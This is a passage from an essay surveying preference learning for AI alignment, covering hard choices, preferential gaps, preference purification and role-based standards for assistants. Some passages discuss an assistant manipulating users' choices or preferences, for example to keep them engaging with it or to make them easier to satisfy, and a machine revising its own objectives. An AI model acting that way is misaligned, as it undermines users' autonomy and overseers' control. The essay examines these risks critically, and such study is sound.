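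All three options are in the Pareto set. The airport hotel is included because it is the cheapest, although few people would want to spend a holiday there. Wang gives a more extreme example, a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option is better in every respect, but nobody finds the choice hard. The Pareto set can also contain two options that a person finds exactly equal, so it does not distinguish gaps from preferences or ties.

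A machine's confidence is no better guide, since equal probabilities for two options may mean either that the machine lacks information or that the options are equally good.

Wang proposes an ensemble, a group of reward models that each use slightly different weights. If all the models rank one option higher, the machine treats this as a preference. If they all give the options equal scores, it treats the options as equal. If their rankings differ, it treats the choice as hard. In the holiday example, suppose that any weight on savings from 0.5 to 0.65 is reasonable. No model then ranks the hotel first, but their rankings of Lisbon and Barcelona differ. These rankings still differ if Lisbon becomes slightly cheaper and its savings score rises to 8.2, so the choice passes the small-improvement test.

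The result depends on the range of weights. With a range of 0.6 to 0.65, every model picks Lisbon and the gap disappears. With a range of 0 to 1, the hotel becomes an option again. Wang presents the ensemble as a concept and does not test it or explain how to find the right range. The machine could learn a set of utility functions from the options a person keeps and rejects. But models also disagree when they haven't seen enough of the person's choices. More data should reduce that kind of disagreement but not real gaps, so the machine would need to keep checking whether the models still disagree as it learns more.

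Wang acknowledges that chatbots complicate the argument because they can explain why a choice between Lisbon and Barcelona is hard. Wang does not count this as identifying a hard choice, since the chatbot is predicting text and has no stake in the holiday. This standard seems too strict for an assistant that only needs to know when to stop and ask, because an accurate prediction that the person will be torn would be enough.

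Wang's practical doubt is more serious. To learn to make such predictions, a chatbot needs data from people who can tell gaps in their preferences from indifference and uncertainty, and Wang thinks most people lack the conceptual training to do this. Nielsen and Rigotti's results are more encouraging, since their subjects almost never said "I don't know" when comparing a gamble with itself. But recognizing that two gambles are identical is much easier than saying why a career choice feels hard.

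### What goes wrong if it can't

Wang describes three problems for AI alignment that follow from the failure to identify gaps:

- Blockage: most moral views that recognise several values give no exact exchange rate between them. Experts could agree on all the relevant values, and agree that a particular choice is hard, but a machine with fixed weights would still rank the options. It would then disagree with every one of them.
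- Untrustworthiness: if Sartre's student had chosen between his mother and the war without any difficulty, people would think something was wrong with him. They may feel the same about a machine that never finds a choice hard.
- Unreliability: someone who picks Lisbon may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it while deciding. Her choice looks the same in all three cases, so a machine trained on it can't reliably learn what she values.

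Blockage is the most serious of these for public decisions. Wang's example is a study by Bertsimas and colleagues of how far a donated liver should travel. Sending livers further gives the sickest patients fairer access across the country, but increases transport time and the risk of damage to the organ. One candidate rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance. Once someone sets the penalty, software can rank every patient, but no medical fact determines what the penalty should be.

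The argument from untrustworthiness is weaker. People have long relied on ordinary software that cannot identify hard choices, as Wang points out, and they don't seem to mind. A machine could also learn to express hesitation without handling the choice any better, and people might then trust it more than they should.

### Should the machine resolve the choice itself?

Once a machine has identified a hard choice, it could defer to a person, pick arbitrarily, or resolve the choice. For Wang, resolving a choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, as Sartre's student would if he thought about what kind of person he wanted to be and decided to fight. A machine would have to revise its own objectives to do this. Some experimental systems can adjust their reward functions, but only within a framework that people designed for their own purposes. Wang calls this the Resolution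 Problem and considers it harder than identifying hard choices.

Ruth Chang thinks a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a person. Wang objects that this would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and could make it dangerous, because a driver can't settle a trade-off between comfort and safety several times a second. Tossing a coin is fast but seems wrong for grave choices. It also makes the machine harder to hold accountable, if machines can be accountable at all, because the outcome no longer depends on the machine's reasoning. Wang therefore sees some reason to let machines resolve hard choices themselves where neither waiting nor tossing a coin is suitable.

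The reasons against letting a machine revise its own objectives include the danger that it will adopt harmful ones and the difficulty of explaining decisions based on objectives that keep changing. Wang reaches no verdict. A personal assistant faces a further objection. If a patient cannot rank two treatments and the assistant, after deliberating, comes to favour the one that offers a longer life, the patient still has no preference. The assistant would be acting on its own ranking, which she would have no more reason to accept than a stranger's.

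### Asking without supplying the answer

An assistant can ask the person which option she prefers, present the options without asking for a ranking, keep the status quo, toss a coin, or pick by a fixed rule. Each has a drawback, and most can influence the preference the assistant is trying to learn.

Asking is most worthwhile when she may have a preference the assistant doesn't know about. Suppose she never errs, and the probability that she has a ranking is q. If she has one, the odds are as in the flight example, so asking gains 4 units over acting at once. If she has a gap, suppose that asking gains nothing. If the inconvenience of a question is c in the same units, asking is worthwhile when 4q > c. With c = 0.5, q has to be above one in eight. If she answers that she can't rank the options, q falls to nearly zero, and asking her again is a waste of time unless she wants to think about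 it. An assistant that accepts only "Lisbon" or "Barcelona" as an answer can't learn that she has no ranking.

Questions can also create the preferences they are meant to reveal. Someone who picks Lisbon because she has to pick something may stick with it later to be consistent. The wording of a question can also change her answer, as it did in the disease problem. An assistant can test for this by asking about the same choice in two ways. If her answer changes with the wording, the assistant should not treat either answer as a settled preference. Asking twice takes more of her time, so it makes more sense for a medical treatment than for a restaurant.

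Presenting the options leaves the decision to her but takes more of her attention. For the liver policies, Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of options, removed any that were worse than another in every respect, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Even a neutral list has to put the options in some order and describe them in some terms, and the format can change the answer, as it did in the beach study. An assistant can't avoid choosing a format, but it can vary the order and use the same measures for every option.

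Keeping the status quo is often the most cautious policy when a change would be hard to undo, but it gives a lot of power to whoever sets the status quo. Suppose an assistant provisionally books Barcelona and asks whether the traveller would rather go to Lisbon. If she has a preferential gap between the two and follows Bewley's rule, she keeps Barcelona. If the assistant had booked Lisbon first, she would have kept that. A developer could measure this effect by randomising the first booking. If 70 per cent of travellers end up in Lisbon when it is booked first, and 30 per cent end up there when Barcelona is booked first, then the first booking determined the destination of at least 40 per cent of travellers.

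The developer's incentives make this worse. Benavoli and colleagues compare several rules for choosing what a machine should propose. Under the one they call "corporate", the machine proposes whatever the person is most likely to accept. They note that companies that charge by use profit when people interact with their systems often. If the machine knows the person's utilities and she never errs, even a small improvement satisfies the rule, so the machine can offer her a slightly better flight today and a slightly better one again tomorrow. If her answers also depend on how the options are presented, the rule favours whichever presentation gets her to agree.

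Tossing a coin takes almost no effort and favours neither option. This matters when an assistant has many users. If a million people have no preference between two newspapers and the assistant always picks the same one, that newspaper gets all million readers, whereas coin tosses would split them about evenly. The assistant should leave an option out of the toss if the person prefers another available one, and it should remember what the person has already given up. Otherwise a series of random swaps could leave them with a worse version of what they started with.

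Picking by a fixed rule takes just as little effort and is more predictable, which makes it the natural choice for a self-driving car. Engineers can test the rule in advance, and other drivers can learn what to expect. But the rule reflects its designer's judgement about how to weigh comfort, speed and risk, so it needs a public justification, unlike a choice between two holidays.

If the assistant does choose for her, by chance or by a rule, it should record that she had no preference. Otherwise, if a coin toss picks Lisbon, a model trained on those records will learn that she prefers Lisbon.

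## Should incoherent preferences be repaired, or should AI aim at something else?

Suppose a woman orders lunch every day through an assistant that shows her a list of dishes. She orders cream cake when desserts are listed first and fruit salad when salads are. The assistant has to list something first, so it influences what she eats whatever its designer intends, and her past orders do not show which list would be better for her.

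Researchers disagree about what the designer of an AI assistant should aim for when a user's choices change with the order in which options are listed. Some would look for a coherent preference behind her conflicting choices, or construct one for her. Others would rely only on the choices she makes regardless of the order. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop treating her preferences as the target and hold the assistant to the standards of its role.

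### Looking behind the behaviour

In *Human Compatible*, Russell accepts that people are irrational, inconsistent and emotional. He estimates that a lifetime contains about twenty trillion choices of how to move one's muscles, so nobody could compare all the lives open to them. But he thinks a machine can learn what people want if it understands how they fall short of rationality. For example, when the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat. An observer who knows that people cannot calculate every consequence of a move will infer that Lee wanted to win and made a mistake.

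Russell treats emotion in a similar way. In his example, a mother slaps her ten-year-old daughter in anger and regrets it at once. Her robot should usually attribute the slap to frustration and a lack of self-control, not to a wish to hurt the child. The robot can also learn from her anger. If she lost her temper because her daughter wouldn't do her homework, that shows how much she wants the girl to do well at school. Russell adds that people's preferences consist partly of love and gratitude, so a machine that ignored every emotional choice would miss much of what they care about.

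Russell also asks whether people really have preferences. He thinks they clearly do at the broadest level, since they would rather avoid extinction, but he finds the details "much murkier". One reason is that people may not know their own tastes. Russell had deliberately never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others compare to sewage. He did not know which group he was in, but he thought there was a fact about it, which someone might be able to learn from his DNA before he took a bite. In other cases, such as comparing two positions in Go, people have the facts but cannot work out what follows from them.

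He therefore treats choices as evidence of a person's preferences, which are about whole future lives. He imagines someone watching two films of lives she could lead and then picking one. He expects that in many cases she would clearly prefer one long before she had seen every detail.

The comparison with durian is convincing for tastes, but less so for hard choices. Sartre's student already understood what was at stake, so two films might leave him as torn as before. It is also unclear whether the viewer's verdict should always count. Russell describes an experiment by Kahneman in which people put a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds, in water one degree warmer but still unpleasant. The great majority chose to repeat the longer trial. Kahneman argues that people remember the worst moment and the end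 of an experience, and mostly neglect its length. Someone comparing two films would also judge from memory, so she might choose the life with more suffering because it ended slightly better.

### Constructing a utility function

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's preferences, has proposed inferring them from the way people think. He uses the term "partial preference" for a mental comparison of two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. People also have meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to care less about money. Armstrong's procedure would collect a person's partial preferences, use her meta-preferences to adjust their weights, and combine them into a single utility function. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent whose preferences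 are contradictory and incomplete.

In a much simplified version for the woman ordering lunch, suppose the cake scores 3 units higher on taste and the salad scores 2 units higher on health, so the cake ranks first. She also wishes she cared more about her health. If the procedure doubles the weight of health, the salad wins by 4 to 3. If it multiplies the weight by only 1.4, the cake still wins, by 3 to 2.8. Her wish doesn't determine which multiplier is right, so the designer has to choose one.

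Armstrong wants an adequate summary of a person's preferences, and does not claim that she already has a finished utility function. He hopes that any reasonable version of the summary will avoid disasters. For example, people sometimes find company painful, but hardly anyone would endorse a world without human contact, so a good summary would rank such a world very low. This defence is plausible for extreme outcomes, but it helps less with choices such as lunch or a career, where reasonable versions can disagree. A single function also fills every gap in her preferences, and a machine given only that function has no information about which rankings came from her and which came from the designer's choice of weights.

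### Is there a rational agent underneath?

Economists had a similar debate about public policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudging" people towards better decisions, imagined a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. They thought the director should arrange the food to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". To do this, the director would work out what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this kind of reconstruction preference purification.

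Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that repairing incoherent preferences treats a person as a rational agent with coherent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes. The economists who use this picture do not explain how the inner agent reasons, or why its reasoning would produce coherent preferences.

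To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, a man with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. Otherwise he is like Joe, an ordinary customer whose choices depend on where the food is placed. They ask whether the position of the cream cake would still affect SuperReasoner's choice, and nothing in the description rules this out. He knows exactly what the cake contains and could easily resist it, but that does not determine how much he wants it when it is in front of him.

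Even when someone's choices are clearly inconsistent, it may be impossible to say which one is the mistake. Infante and colleagues cite an experiment in which some students could choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug first and could then sell it. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Being given the mug first is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

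Mistakes are easier to identify when the options can be ranked objectively, which is not true of an apple and a chocolate bar. When energy companies sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, many customers fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to call this an error, because price gives an objective ranking of the tariffs.

The difference matters when someone acts on another person's behalf. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) considered a doctor who must treat an unconscious patient and knows her preferences only from her inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They proposed fitting a model that includes her biases, removing the biases, and using the corrected model to choose her treatment. Suppose a treatment has an even chance of adding three good years to her life or taking two away. Her answers suggest that she counts losses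 double, so the treatment's value to her is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 × 2 = −0.5, and she would refuse it. If the doctor counts her losses only once, the value becomes 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and she gets the treatment. This is a good correction if the extra weight on losses came from the survey's wording, but not if she cares more about keeping the years she has than about gaining new ones.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. A purified preference can then be one that belongs to a coherent set, even if no hidden process inside her produces it. This answers the psychological objection, but it does not determine which of her two prices for the mug to change, since either raising the lower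 one or cutting the higher one would make her valuations coherent.

Hausman also responded to the criticism. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. Thoma (2020) finds the critique powerful and describes the underlying problem as how economists can avoid paternalism when people's choices do not fit a single ranking.

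### Keeping only what choices settle

Bernheim and Rangel (2009) offer a way to rank some options without deciding which of two conflicting choices was the mistake. Their rule can be stated as follows:

x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available.

The word "never" covers every way of presenting the options that the observer considers irrelevant to her welfare, such as the order of a list. Suppose the lunch menu has a slice of cake, a fruit salad for 4 dollars and an identical salad from another kitchen for 5 dollars. The woman's orders are as follows:

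| Dishes available | Desserts at the top | Salads at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Cake and $4 salad | Cake | $4 salad |
| Cake and $5 salad | Cake | $5 salad |
| $4 salad and $5 salad | $4 salad | $4 salad |
| All three | Cake | $4 salad |

She never orders the more expensive salad when the cheaper one is available, so the rule ranks the cheaper one higher. It does not rank the cake against either salad, because her choice between cake and salad changes with the order of the list.

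The resulting ranking is incomplete but cannot contain a cycle. Suppose the rule ranked x above y, y above z, and z above x, and she had to choose from all three. She could not choose any of them, because an option ranked above it would always be available. But she has to choose something, so the rule cannot produce such a cycle. Someone could therefore extend her ranking to a complete one, as Steele and Stefánsson's standard requires.

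Her ranking also has the pattern that the small-improvement test detects, since making the salad a dollar cheaper still leaves it unranked against the cake. But she may have had a clear preference each time she ordered. The rule leaves the two dishes unranked whether a person is torn between them or has firm preferences that change with the list.

The main objection is that the rule may leave a designer with too little to act on. If one person valued the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling, the rule would not rank the mug against any sum in between. A single reversal is enough to erase a ranking, so random slips can erase rankings too. A designer could ignore rare reversals, but would then have to decide how rare they must be.

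According to Infante and colleagues, Bernheim and Rangel suggest obtaining more rankings by discarding choices made when something impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or do what she intended. Suppose the assistant's records show that she ordered cake without scrolling down to the salads. If the designer discards those orders, both salads rank above the cake and her ranking is complete. But if she also ordered salad without scrolling down to the desserts, the designer has to discard those orders too, and the cake is unranked again. Deciding what counts as impaired is a form of purification, though a more modest one than reconstructing what an ideal reasoner would want.

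The rule also treats any mistake a person makes every time as a preference. If a smoker wishes he could quit but always chooses to smoke, the rule ranks smoking above going without unless the designer treats addiction as an impairment. The rule is most useful as a safeguard against options that people reject under any description, such as extinction, which is Russell's example.

### Standards for a role

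Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that most work on AI alignment gives preferences too large a part. They call this approach preferentist and identify four assumptions behind it:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function that represents their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, so designers should build and analyse AI systems as if they do.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences.
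- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

One criticism Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make is that a preference ranks options but leaves out the reasons for the ranking. Suppose one customer orders the salad because she has diabetes and another because it is cheap. An assistant would need to know their reasons to predict what each would want if the kitchen added a sugary dressing or raised the price. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first judges the options by separate values, such as taste and health, then weighs these judgements against one another as far as she can, and finally acts. On this account, the order of dishes on the menu may affect how she weighs taste against health without changing what she thinks about either.

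Another criticism is that preferences change. If someone changes her mind because she has learned something, an assistant can reasonably follow the better-informed preference. But people also take up new ways of life, or lower their hopes because their circumstances are oppressive, and then neither the old preference nor the new one is better informed. An assistant that aims only to satisfy current preferences might also change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. Averaging a person's past, present and future preferences would require a decision about how much each should count.

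Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that designers align an AI system with standards suited to its role. In their view, developers already do this to some extent. An annotator who compares two chatbot responses usually judges which is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which she would want for herself. Her answers are evidence about the standard that the system is meant to meet.

They accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. For a general assistant, they describe an ideal with four parts:

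- It does not assume that it knows a person's preferences, or that her preferences in one setting apply in another.
- When she faces a hard choice, it helps her to make an informed decision and does not pretend to know which option is better.
- It understands her values, which can take priority over her immediate requests, and lets them change without manipulating them.
- It respects other people. If she wants to hurt someone out of anger, it may try to dissuade her, and it may refuse to help her do it.

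Giving a general assistant a separate score for each task would not remove its incentive to influence which tasks the user requests. If it earns 10 points for a grocery order and 4 for a travel plan, and maximises its total, it gains by persuading the user to ask for groceries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building on Thornley's work on shutdown, so that the assistant ranks outcomes within a given sequence of tasks but not between different sequences. Their solution relies on the assistant having incomplete preferences, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to engineer this at scale.

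The people affected would have to agree on the standards, and a majority vote may be the wrong way to settle them. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think there is a case for giving the copyright holders a veto. For judgements about harm, they suggest giving more weight to the people it would affect most.

### When the standards conflict

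Wang replies that standards for a role can produce hard choices of their own. Suppose the woman told her assistant last month that she wanted to eat less sugar, and today she asks for cake. A good assistant should respect both her values and her freedom to decide. If it puts the salads first, it promotes her stated goal but also influences today's decision. People who agree on both standards may have no exact rate for trading one against the other.

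Wang also expects preference data to remain important, partly because there is so much of it. The alternatives depend more on experts, which makes them less democratic. Wang objects that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat incommensurability as a form of bounded rationality. This objection seems unfair, since they attribute gaps in preferences to the variety of people's values and deny that rationality requires complete preferences.

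The objection about conflicting standards is good, but it does not defeat the proposal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' standard for hard choices is to inform the person and let her decide. That is often possible when the choice is about lunch, but a self-driving car has no time to ask, so somebody still has to choose its rule in advance.

Li (2026) supports the proposal in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* and applies it to healthcare. Nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while doctors may concentrate on diagnosis and treatment. A developer who pooled their preferences could miss this difference. Both professions share four principles: autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm. But these principles also illustrate Wang's point. If a patient refuses a treatment that would help her, respecting her autonomy conflicts with doing good, and the principles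 are not ranked.

Li warns that asking communities to set the standards could make existing inequalities worse, because some communities are better equipped to discuss and communicate what they want. It may also be hard to check whether a model follows the agreed standards. Li cites a study by Khan and colleagues (2025), which found that survey tests of a language model's cultural values failed basic requirements such as stability, so an apparent match can result from how the test was designed.

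### One user, three designs

Designers who accepted different approaches from among these would treat the woman who orders lunch differently. Suppose that one evening she also asks the assistant to send her manager an angry email, the kind she has always deleted when calm.

| Designer's aim | The lunch list | The angry email |
|---|---|---|
| Repair her preferences | Estimate what she would order with full attention and self-control, and put that first | Treat the request partly as a sign of anger, and check whether she would still want to send it when calm |
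| Keep only unambiguous choices | Put the cheaper salad above the dearer one, and find another basis for placing the cake | Leave sending and deleting unranked, unless anger counts as an impairment |
| Meet the standards of a good assistant | Ask whether she wants help eating less sugar, and tell her how the list is ordered | Suggest waiting until morning, and refuse if the email would seriously harm someone |

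All three designers could reasonably build in a delay before sending the email, but they would disagree about what to do if she insists on sending it. A designer who trusts the repaired preference has a reason to hold the email back, because on that view she already decided when she was calm. Russell's own machines would be more cautious, because they remain uncertain about what she wants. She may have deleted the earlier emails out of fear and now be angry enough to make a fair complaint. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the designer has no ranking to enforce unless he discards her angry choices. The standards of a good assistant favour sending the email if it contains nothing worse than a complaint, because the decision is hers.

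The assistant can't learn from those standards what she likes to eat or what she usually regrets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it would still have to learn each user's preferences, but they regard this as separate from learning how to help her.
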